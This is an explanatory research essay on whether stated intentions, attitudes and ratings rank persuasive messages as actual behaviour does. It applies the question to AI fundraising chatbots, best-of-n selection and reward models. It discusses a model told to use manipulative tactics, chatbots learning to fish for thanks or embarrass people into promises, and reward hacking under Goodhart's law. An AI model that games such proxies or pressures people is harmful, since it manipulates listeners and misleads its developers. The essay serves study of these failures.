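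Larger effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz reported this pattern in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), which they summarise on MarketingProfs, a website for marketers. They studied customers of a French online grocer and buyers of cars and computers in the United States. In each case, they compared consumers who had answered questions about what they intended to buy with similar consumers who hadn't.

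To compare surveyed and unsurveyed consumers, the researchers had to estimate the intentions of people nobody had asked. They used the survey answers to fit a formula that predicted intentions from demographic details and past behaviour. They then applied it to everyone and compared the predictions with purchases in each group. On average, the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% higher among surveyed consumers.

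Asking people about their intentions made those with positive intentions buy more and those with negative intentions buy less, probably because they remembered their intentions and stuck to them. Chandon and colleagues call this self-generated validity, because measuring an intention makes it a better predictor. At the grocer, each extra point of predicted intention on a five-point scale was associated with €52.71 more profit among surveyed customers and €23.95 more among the others. If asking inflates psychologists' average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour by the same proportion as in the three shopping studies, the correlation among people who never took a survey would be about 0.34. This is only a rough guide, since the behaviour psychologists measured is very different from shopping.

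The drop in purchases among people with negative intentions is also evidence that the surveys didn't simply make everyone like the company more. But some people may still have said "yes" to be polite and then bought nothing.

A charity that asks listeners about their intentions and then records their gifts may therefore find a closer link between the two than it would among donors it hadn't asked. Comparisons between messages are safer. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* explains that researchers running randomised trials usually assume that measurement affects every group equally, so its effects cancel out. That assumption would fail if, for example, the question reinforced the enthusiasm one message had created and the doubts another had raised.

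### When a bias changes the ranking

For any two messages,

difference in stated intentions = difference in gifts + difference in bias

where the bias is how far the number of people who say they will give exceeds the number who do. If the bias is the same for both messages, the last term is zero, and stated intentions rank them correctly however large the bias is.

Suppose a charity randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of three groups. The first group gets no appeal, the second reads a message explaining what £10 would buy, and the third reads a message that makes refusing embarrassing, perhaps by asking whether they could really walk past a hungry child.

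| | Give | Say they will give, if the bias is equal | Say they will give, if embarrassment adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Message explaining what £10 buys | 150 | 350 | 350 |
| Message making refusal embarrassing | 120 | 320 | 470 |

When the bias is equal, 200 more people in every group say they will give than do. This inflates stated intentions, but they still correctly put the explanatory message 30 people ahead of the embarrassing one. In the last column, embarrassment leads another 150 people to say they will give and then not do so. Compared with no appeal, the embarrassing message now raises stated intentions by 170 people but gifts by only 20. It is 120 people ahead of the explanatory message on stated intentions, but 30 behind on gifts.

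Only this message-dependent bias misleads training. The constant 200 cancels out when a reward model learns from comparisons, but the extra 150 promises would count in favour of the embarrassing text. Embarrassment would reverse the ranking here even if it produced only slightly more than 30 extra promises per thousand people, and two competent appeals could easily differ by less than that in real gifts.

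Random assignment spreads careless respondents evenly across the messages, so their effects should mostly cancel out. If a tenth of people answer "yes" or "no" at random, a 10-percentage-point difference between two messages shrinks to 9 points, but the same message still scores higher. Social desirability and demand effects are more worrying, because a message can easily strengthen them by moralising, flattering the listener or making it obvious which answer is welcome.

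A bias can reverse a ranking even when it affects every individual by the same rule. Murphy and colleagues estimate that a stated $7 corresponds to a real $4 and a stated $27 to a real $10. If those estimates hold for individual donors, a message that gets all of 100 people to promise $7 raises $700 in promises and $400 in gifts. A message that gets 30 of the 100 to promise $27 and the rest to promise nothing raises more in promises ($810) but less in gifts ($300).

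*#LetsUnlitterUK* describes a possible real case. It tested several interventions to get people to post messages against littering. Only the most systematically designed one raised people's intentions to post, and in exploratory analyses, none affected how much people posted. Someone choosing by stated intentions would have picked that intervention, even though it had no clear advantage in behaviour. Bias may not explain this difference, since people often fail to act on sincere intentions too, and the researchers had designed that intervention to change intentions.

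### Corrections

Forecasters who correct intentions with past purchase rates can use a separate rate for each point on the answer scale. According to MarketingProfs, the ACNielsen BASES forecasting model assumes 75% of people who tick the top box will buy. If 100 people tick the top box, 200 tick the next one, and the rate for the second box is 30%, the forecast is 75 + 60 = 135 buyers. Self-generated validity makes forecasters too confident in such forecasts, because the rates come from people who answered a survey, and most customers never do.

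Weighting can correct the forecast total but may still rank the messages wrongly. In the charity example, 150 of the 350 people who say "yes" after the explanatory message give, or 43%. Applying that rate to the embarrassing message gives a forecast of 201 donors, but only 120 people donate. The developer would need a separate rate for each message and could find those rates only by measuring gifts.

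Researchers can also try to get a more accurate answer in the first place. After a "yes", they can ask people how certain they are and count only those who are very sure. They can also read out a "cheap talk" script, which typically warns that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. A third method, consequentiality, is to tell people that their answers may affect what happens. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that all three methods reduce the bias.

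Cheap talk scripts lowered stated values by about 20% on average across the 67 studies in Penn and Hu (2019), *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*. A 20% reduction would slightly overcorrect the 21% overstatement for consumer goods (1.21 × 0.8 ≈ 0.97), but would leave a twofold overstatement at 1.6 times the actual value. The scripts worked better when the original bias was larger, and when researchers combined them with other corrections or reminded people of their budgets.

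These techniques might also reduce message-dependent bias, but the evidence comes mainly from studies of what people would pay, with much less from comparisons of persuasive messages. A certainty question would help if people who said "yes" out of embarrassment admitted that they weren't sure, but the same embarrassment may also lead them to say they are "very sure".

A more direct remedy is to give people's answers financial consequences. In a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, people state the most they would pay for a product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone whose stated maximum is at least as high as the price has to buy at that price, and everyone else goes without. People therefore do best by stating what the product is worth to them. Suppose a mug is worth £6 to someone. If they say £8 and the price is £7, they have to pay £1 more than the mug is worth to them.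 If they say £5 and the price is £5.50, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them.

A charity can measure donations more simply, by letting people give away part of a bonus. A lottery makes this cheaper. If everyone decides in advance how much of a £10 bonus they would donate, and one person in ten then receives the bonus minus their promised gift, the bonuses cost £1 per participant instead of £10. Researchers use the same principle in shopping studies, where they pick one of a participant's choices at random and make it binding.

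Even real payments depend somewhat on the study's design. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to real values was about a fifth higher in studies that ran practice auctions first, which may mean that practice changes what people bid. With real money at stake, a message can still embarrass people into giving, but it is rewarded only when someone would rather pay than refuse.

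## Do the messages that win on stated measures also win on behaviour?

A stated measure can reverse the behavioural ranking of two messages if one of them increases the measure's bias. To find out how often this happens, researchers must score the same messages on a stated measure and on behaviour, then compare the rankings. Few have done this with language models, so much of the evidence comes from advertisements and text messages written by people.

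### Ratings of persuasiveness

Health campaigners often show people several draft messages, ask how convincing each one is, and use the winner. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) supported this practice. It pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people thought a message was and their attitude to what it advocated, but this correlation was across people rather than across messages.

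In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

O'Keefe's explanation is that ratings may reflect differences between people more than differences between messages. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find most anti-smoking advertisements convincing, and is also fairly likely to quit. A committed smoker will probably do neither. Ratings would then predict who quits even if none of the advertisements had any effect.

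Something similar may have happened in *The Bots of Persuasion*, where 360 people each talked to one of eight charity chatbots with different personalities. Participants who found their chatbot more trustworthy and competent gave more. Yet participants tended to give more after talking to a pessimistic chatbot than an optimistic one, even though they found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities overall, so this is only weak evidence that the less trusted chatbots were better fundraisers.

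Other researchers still defend ratings. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys about messages that appeal to fear, and concluded that finding a message persuasive leads to being persuaded, not the other way round. If so, raising a message's rating should raise its effect, other things being equal. But messages differ in other ways, and O'Keefe's 151 pairs suggest that these often outweigh differences in rating.

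*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) as newer evidence for ratings. In this randomised trial with 1,514 adolescents, anti-vaping advertisements that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. However, susceptibility is also self-reported, so the trial compares one stated measure with another.

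*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared ratings of charity appeals with real donations. Each participant read six short social media posts for six cancer charities, rated the posts, and divided a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different kind of reader. The table shows the results of the second experiment, which had 642 participants. The ratings in the last three rows are simple averages of the ratings for the AI and human posts.

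| Type of post | Share of bonus per post | Rated persuasiveness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 13.3% | 4.81 |
| Written by people | 10.5% | 4.46 |
| Personalised to the reader | 13.7% | 4.73 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.67 |
| Personalised to someone else | 11.0% | 4.50 |

The AI posts did better on both measures, as in the first experiment. The three levels of personalisation also ranked in the same order on both, but the gaps between them differed in size. Correct personalisation raised donations by about a quarter but hardly changed the ratings. Personalising a post to the wrong reader lowered the ratings of AI posts but made almost no difference to donations compared with a generic post. A developer who relied on ratings would learn to avoid mismatched posts but would see little reason to personalise posts at all.

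These ratings may also agree with donations more closely than most ratings would. One of the three items was "This social media post makes me want to donate", which is close to a stated intention. The same people gave the ratings and the money within a few minutes of each other, so some may have tried to be consistent.

### Attitudes and intentions

Attitudes and intentions have a much better record than ratings at predicting which message works better. O'Keefe argued in 2013 that they rank messages much as behaviour does. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024) gives the counts from his later review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*. The table compares these counts with the result for ratings. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

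| Measure used to choose between two messages | Comparisons | How often it picked the more effective one |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | 151 | 58% |
| Attitudes | 60 | 82% |
| Stated intentions | 109 | 94% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others because it includes effects on attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Tappin and Hewitt infer from the other two rows that messages' effects on a stated measure and their effects on behaviour correlate at 0.85 or higher.

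Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because each comparison comes from within a single study. If the same participants supplied both measures, a group that happened to contain more enthusiastic people would tend to score higher on both, even if the two messages were equally good. For two equally good messages, and errors that follow a bell curve,

share of comparisons that agree = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

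where r is the correlation between the two measures across individuals. With Sheeran's average of 0.53 for intentions and behaviour, the share is 68%. Chance is therefore a tougher benchmark than 50%, but 94% is still far above it. Self-reported behaviour could inflate the agreement further, just as it inflates correlations across individuals.

Most pairs of messages also differ very little in their effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to present both sides, and found small average differences. Small differences limit the damage from picking the wrong message, but they also make it hard to measure whether stated measures and behaviour rank messages the same way.

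### From surveys to real campaigns

A developer who tests messages on paid survey participants needs the winning message to work on people who aren't paid to read it. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, tested whether this holds for text messages about COVID-19 boosters. They ran three randomised trials at UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, and analysed data from 314,824 patients.

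One trial tested five messages that added something to a simple reminder with a booking link. One explained how the new booster differed from earlier vaccines, and another praised patients for completing their first course. In an online experiment with 1,774 American adults, these additions raised stated intentions to get a booster. Among the trial's patients, they did not detectably increase vaccinations over the simple reminder.

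Another trial encouraged patients to get a flu jab at the same appointment. Both behavioural scientists and laypeople had predicted this would work, but it did no better than the simple reminder either. The remaining trial used messages that had worked in earlier field experiments, such as telling patients to "claim your dose", and these again increased vaccinations.

This is evidence against choosing messages by intentions or forecasts, but the online experiment and the trial differed in more than what they measured. The online participants were different people from the patients, and they were paid for their attention, whereas a patient could ignore the text. The additions might also have had no effect on the patients' intentions, which the researchers did not measure.

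Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for the correlation between messages' effects in a survey and in a real campaign is 0.5, well below the 0.85 for stated measures and behaviour within the same study. They also consider 0.2 and 0.8, because very few researchers have tested the same messages in both settings. Their model of message testing shows what these numbers mean in practice. If the survey is large enough for sampling error not to matter, then

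expected gain over an average message = ρ × (τ/μ) × m

Here ρ is the correlation between survey and campaign effects, μ is the average effect of a message, and τ is the standard deviation of effects across messages. m is how many standard deviations above the average the best of the tested messages is expected to be, which is about 1.16 for five messages. If τ/μ is 0.4, Tappin and Hewitt's best guess, choosing the survey's winner out of five gives a message 23% more effective than average when ρ is 0.5, 37% when ρ is 0.8, and 9% when ρ is 0.2. An imperfect stated measure can therefore still be worth using, unless its correlation with behaviour is close to zero.

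### The petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between success on stated measures and success on behaviour when they tested chatbots on real petitions. They ran two experiments with UK adults, one in September 2025 with 8,000 responses and another in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so there were 14,779 participants in total. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, pig farming and child poverty. The control group chatted about a neutral topic.

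The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour. The table shows the difference from the control group.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp (8p) | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | Not measured |

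The effect on clicking came partly from the child poverty petition and was no longer significant when that petition was excluded. The other results were fairly consistent across petitions.

To compare attitudes with behaviour, the researchers measured support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after each conversation. In the first experiment, the effects on support and on signing had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions of the chatbot, one for each combination of five models and three kinds of instruction.

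The second experiment compared eight persuasive strategies, and the correlation between their effects on support and their effects on signing was 0.18. Two of the strategies gave facts, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action achieves. Five others were arousing emotion, planning when and how to sign, describing the listener as someone who acts on their values, building up from small commitments to larger ones, and getting the listener to imagine regretting doing nothing. In the eighth, the model could combine the other seven freely.

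Giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for increasing support and the least effective for increasing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for building up commitments, 21.2 for planning, and 23.7 for the combined strategy. A campaigner who chose the strategy that most increased support would therefore have got about a third fewer extra signatures than one who chose the strategy that most increased signing.

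How much people said they had learned would have been a similarly poor guide to signing. Versions that people said taught them more had larger effects on support (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but the correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative (−0.15 and −0.16).

Part of the reason may be that attitudes and behaviour changed in different people. The effects on support were mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, and the effects on signing were mostly among people who had. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale has changed their mind considerably but probably still won't sign, while someone who starts at 6 may only need a reason to sign now. Prior supporters had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the pattern.

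### How much the missing correlation proves

Fifteen versions and eight strategies are very few data points for estimating a correlation. Fisher's method gives a rough 95% confidence interval. It converts r to a quantity z that is easier to work with:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

where n is the number of versions. For the first experiment, r = 0.05 gives z = 0.05, with a standard error of 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval of about −0.47 to 0.55. For the second experiment, the interval is about −0.60 to 0.78. Pooling the two gives a correlation of 0.09 and an interval of about −0.37 to 0.51.

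These results are hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.85 or more for human-written messages, but they don't rule out a moderate correlation. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess of 0.5 is just inside the pooled interval. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the 15 versions as independent even though they share five models and three kinds of instruction.

A correlation is also harder to detect because the strategies differed little in their effects on signing, so sampling error can change their ranking. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so the best strategy was about twelve times as effective as the worst. Effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points.

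In the second experiment, roughly 31% of the variance between the strategies' measured effects on signing was probably noise. This estimate comes from the test of whether those effects differed, which gave a statistic of 22.4. If the strategies had all been equally good, the statistic would have averaged 7, and 7/22.4 is about 31%. Noise of this size would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.5, so it can't by itself explain the observed correlation of 0.18. Noise may matter more in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people per version.

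The result for issue information is stronger evidence than either correlation, because the researchers planned this comparison before the second experiment and it doesn't depend on ranking all eight strategies. Issue information raised signing by about 4 percentage points less than the other strategies did on average. With around 1,000 people per strategy, that difference is more than twice its standard error. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that giving more facts about an issue helps more with attitudes than with signatures, even if the overall correlation remains uncertain.

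These experiments also tested attitudes, not stated intentions. For human-written messages, intentions agreed with behaviour more often than attitudes did. Ranking the chatbots by people's intention to sign might well have been more accurate than ranking them by support for the petition, especially since supporters who hadn't yet signed could change their intention without changing their opinion.

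### Beliefs, commitments and money

Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured both beliefs and commitments. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a riskier one. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one fund, or read cards with arguments for one fund, and divided the money again. Afterwards, they could ask to see a financial adviser and could invest a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, and could then ask to see a health adviser or give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

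The table shows where the model had a larger effect than the cards.

| | Belief | In-principle commitment | Monetary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Larger | Larger (signing a petition) | No clear difference (donating) |
| Finance | Larger | No clear difference (seeing an adviser) | Larger (investing a bonus) |
| Health | Larger only for reversing beliefs, when told to manipulate | No clear difference (seeing an adviser) | No clear difference (paying for a trial) |

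A developer who measured only beliefs would have concluded that the model could influence people in all three domains, but could not have told which actions would follow. Some of the gap between beliefs and actions probably comes from the actions themselves, since asking for an adviser, for example, could mean that someone wants to act on a new belief or that they still doubt it. The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictional, so the monetary results show what people did when they thought their bonus was at stake, not what they would do with a familiar charity or product.

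Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, rather than only giving it a side to argue for, made it significantly better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards in finance and at reversing beliefs in health. The two versions did not differ significantly in getting any kind of commitment. As in the petition experiments, changing the instructions seemed to affect what people thought more than what they did.

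Populations also ranked differently on belief change and commitments. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although their beliefs strengthened less often. This comparison includes people who only read the cards, so it doesn't show that the model was better at getting Indian participants to act. But it suggests that a developer can't use the relationship between beliefs and commitments in one country to predict commitments in another.

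Results like these can exaggerate the disagreement between measures, because an effect can be significant on one measure and not on another even when it is about the same size on both. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested four talking avatars that discussed sustainability with participants. All four made people choose more sustainable products on a screen than a control group did, but only one, a beluga whale, significantly improved their environmental attitudes. Direct tests did not establish that the whale improved attitudes more than every other avatar did. Participants also didn't buy the products, so their choices were closer to stated intentions than to observed purchases.

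### Why persuaders can rank alike when strategies do not

The evidence looks more consistent when researchers compare persuaders instead of strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically had around 10,000 canvassing conversations. In text chats about policy, the AI models changed attitudes by 5.9 pp more than the canvassers did. In the Save the Children experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 14.7 pp more of the £1 bonus than canvassers from the same firm, who raised 6.6 pp more than a neutral chat did. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

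So the AI won on both measures, as it did against human writers in the experiments by Caffier and colleagues. Yet in the petition experiments, the best strategy for attitudes was the worst for signing. Both results make sense if a persuader's effect has a general part, which helps with everything, and a part specific to each outcome:

effect on attitudes = general ability + attitude-specific part
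effect on behaviour = general ability + behaviour-specific part

If the two specific parts are unrelated and vary equally, then

correlation between the two effects = variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of a specific part)

Suppose the specific parts have a standard deviation of 2 pp. If the persuaders' general ability has a standard deviation of 6 pp, the correlation is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9. If their general ability is nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or about 0.06.

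AI models and canvassers differ in many ways that could help with any kind of persuasion. The AI could write long replies full of factual claims almost instantly, while the canvassers had to type theirs. Participants in the donation experiment also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. Its lead was largest on helping them plan how to donate (15.0 pp). These higher ratings might partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, but they are consistent with a large difference in general ability.

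The eight strategies in the petition experiments, by contrast, all used the same few models, so general ability stayed roughly constant and the conversations differed mainly in what they spent time on. A chatbot that spends seven minutes giving facts about pig farming has less time to help a sympathetic listener decide to sign. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) proposes, on theoretical grounds, that strategies aimed at beliefs, attitudes and behaviour work best on different outcomes, depending partly on what the audience already believes.

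The comparison with canvassers is weaker evidence for stated measures than it appears. With only two kinds of persuader, the two measures would agree on the winner half the time by chance. The researchers also told the AI to use facts about the issue when changing attitudes, but facts about what a donation achieves when raising money. They chose the second approach because it had changed behaviour in the petition experiments. The AI's wins therefore don't show that a version chosen for changing attitudes would also have raised the most money.

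If this explanation is right, a stated measure should be most useful for detecting large differences, such as whether a new model persuades better than an old one. It should be much less reliable for choosing among 12 replies from the same model, as best-of-n selection does at every turn, because those replies all reflect the same general ability to persuade.

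## How does optimisation exploit the errors in a signal?

The message that wins best-of-n selection may be better at getting people to act, or it may have some other quality that raises its score. A developer can use a simple model to estimate how much of each to expect.

### What the best of twelve messages is worth

Suppose a charity's chatbot writes several candidate messages, each with a true effect on the share of people who give. The developer can't see these effects, only a signal that correlates with them.

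| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of candidate messages | 12 |
| σ (sigma) | Standard deviation of the true effects across messages | 2 pp |
| ρ (rho) | Correlation, across messages, between the signal and the true effect | 0.5 |
| m(n) | How many standard deviations above average the highest of n random draws from a bell curve is, on average | 1.63 |

If true effects and signals both follow bell curves, then

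expected gain over an average message = ρ × σ × m(n)

The message with the highest signal is, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean signal. Each standard deviation on the signal corresponds, on average, to only ρ standard deviations in true effect, so the expected gain from choosing that message is ρ × m(n) standard deviations. Multiplying by σ converts this gain to percentage points. Tappin and Hewitt's estimates for message testing follow the same logic but express the gain relative to the average message's effect.

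With 12 candidates and σ = 2 pp, the gains are as follows.

| Correlation (ρ) | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 × 1.63 | 3.3 pp |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 × 1.63 | 2.6 pp |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 × 1.63 | 1.6 pp |
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 2 × 1.63 | 0.16 pp |

The last row uses the correlation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured between effects on attitudes and on signing. With that correlation, choosing the best of 12 messages brings in about one extra donor for every 600 people.

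The 2 pp value for σ is an assumption, but the petition experiments suggest it is reasonable. Effects on signing ranged over 7.5 pp across eight strategies, and eight draws from a bell curve typically span about 2.85 standard deviations. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 pp, or 2.2 pp after removing the 31% of the variance that was probably noise. Twelve replies from one model with the same instructions may well vary less than that, which would shrink all the gains in proportion.

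The benefit of generating more candidates grows slowly, because m(n) is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Improving the signal from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.8 helps about as much as going from 12 candidates to 130.

The rest of the selection pressure goes into whatever else raises the signal. If we measure everything in standard deviations, the signal is

signal = ρ × (effect on behaviour) + √(1 − ρ²) × (everything else)

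At ρ = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 12 messages is on average 0.8 standard deviations above average in its effect on behaviour, and 1.4 above average in everything else that affects the score. At ρ = 0.05, the figures are 0.08 and 1.63. The other influences on the score could be harmless, such as a friendly tone, or they could include how awkward the message makes it to say no.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split for a signal that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high signal raises the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp and the signal's errors have a standard deviation of about 3.5 pp. The signal then has a standard deviation of 4 pp and a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects. The best of 12 messages will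 look 6.5 pp better than average, but only a quarter of that, 1.6 pp, is real.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, just as the reward model has usually overrated the text it scores highest.

### Trading bias against noise

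Real behaviour would be a perfect signal in this model if a developer could show each message to everyone. With a small test group, however, one message may do well because its readers happened to be generous. If a share p of people act and N people see each message, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/N, and

correlation between measured and true effects = σ / √(σ² + p(1 − p)/N)

This is a special case of a formula that Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed at Google for judging any proxy:

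quality of a signal = ρ / √(1 + chance variance / variance of the signal's true effects across messages)

The numerator penalises bias, and the denominator penalises noise. For behaviour, ρ is 1 and only the noise matters. A noise-free stated score has a quality of exactly ρ. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the number of people per message at which measured behaviour ranks messages as well as the stated score does:

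N = [p(1 − p) / σ²] × [ρ² / (1 − ρ²)]

If 30% of people give and σ is 2 pp (0.02), the first bracket is 0.21/0.0004 = 525. For ρ = 0.5, the second is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so N is 175. As a check, the chance error with 175 people has a standard deviation of √(0.21/175), or about 3.5 pp, which gives ρ = 2/√(2² + 3.5²) ≈ 0.5.

The table adds an invented purchase that only 2% of people make, where messages differ by a standard deviation of just 0.1 pp.

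| | Gifts (30% act, σ = 2 pp) | Purchases (2% act, σ = 0.1 pp) |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) / σ² | 525 | 19,600 |
| People per message to match a stated score with ρ = 0.5 | 175 | about 6,500 |
| People per message to match a stated score with ρ = 0.8 | about 930 | about 35,000 |

With fewer people than this, the developer would do better to rank messages by the stated score, even though it is biased. At about £2 for each listener's time, testing 12 messages would cost about £4,200 with 175 people per message and about £22,000 with 930. A large charity could afford this for gifts. For purchases, matching a stated score with ρ = 0.8 would take over 400,000 people.

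These figures make stated signals look better than they are because they assume the signals have no noise. That is roughly true of an AI judge that always gives the same text the same rating, but not of a survey. Suppose that half of listeners say they will give, and that this share varies across messages with a standard deviation of 4 pp. If the developer surveys as many people per message as it observes, behaviour becomes a better signal than a stated intention with ρ = 0.8 at about 500 people per message instead of 930. With ρ = 0.5, behaviour is the better signal at any sample size.

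However, a reward model can learn what successful messages have in common, so it doesn't need a precise result for each one. A developer with thousands of messages may therefore need far fewer people per message than the table suggests, for either kind of signal.

Noise is also easier to detect than bias. If a message looked 6.5 pp better than average because its test group was generous, its advantage will shrink to about 1.6 pp when the developer measures gifts from a new group. But a message that looked better because it embarrassed people into saying yes will probably get just as many promises in a second survey.

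Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that no proxy is best for every experiment. A small experiment needs a signal with little noise, even if it is somewhat biased, while a very large one can use a noisier signal that is closer to the goal. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) found proxies for a large recommendation system that were eight times as sensitive as its main long-term metric and consistently moved in the same direction. Meta made the same kind of trade when it chose clicks over purchases, a choice Jiang and colleagues explain by how noisy purchases are.

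### How noisy real sales are

The invented purchase example may be optimistic, because customers also differ in how much they spend. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and financial firms. Although most of the experiments reached millions of people, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A typical experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a campaign that lost much of the money spent on it from one that was highly profitable.

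*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) works through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. But sales during the campaign average $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Even this very successful campaign would explain only about 0.0005% of the variance in sales.

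An experiment with 200,000 people, half of whom saw the advertisements, would detect an effect 26% of the time, compared with about 95% for an experiment with two million people. Only 3 of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

Choosing between two texts for the same campaign is harder still, since they usually differ by less than the campaign's whole effect. If the effects of texts vary by 40% of the average effect, which is Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for messages, σ is 14 cents. With the variance of individual sales in place of p(1 − p), the first bracket becomes (75/0.14)², or about 287,000. Matching a noise-free stated score with ρ = 0.5 would then require measuring sales for about 96,000 people per text, and matching one with ρ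 = 0.8 would require about 510,000.

Sales records from ordinary campaigns may cover many more people, but they don't solve this problem because advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. Lewis and Rao calculate that an uncorrected difference between people who saw the ads and people who didn't would severely bias the estimate of the ads' effect, even if it explained only 0.0002% of the variance in sales.

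Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Donations in a paid experiment are also much less noisy than retail sales, because nobody can give more than the £1 bonus. But the cap makes it harder to detect a message that is unusually good at producing large gifts.

### When the correlation breaks down

In the small model, choosing from more candidates never lowers the expected gain as long as ρ is above zero, so a weak signal wastes effort but does no harm. Real optimisation can do harm because developers usually measure ρ on ordinary messages, then use the signal to search for highly unusual ones, where ρ may be different.

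The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table applies them to the charity.

| Variant | How the signal fails | Possible example |
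|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the signal also selects for its errors | A message wins partly because its test group was generous |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds | Mild urgency raises both promises and gifts, but extreme urgency raises only promises |
| Causal | The signal and the goal have a common cause, and the optimiser changes the signal without changing that cause | Convinced listeners tend to thank the chatbot and to give, so a chatbot learns to fish for thanks |
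| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal games the signal | An agency paid for each promise looks for people who will promise anything |

The small model includes only the regressional variant. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of bell-curve noise can't by itself make the true reward fall as the signal rises, so any fall must have another cause.

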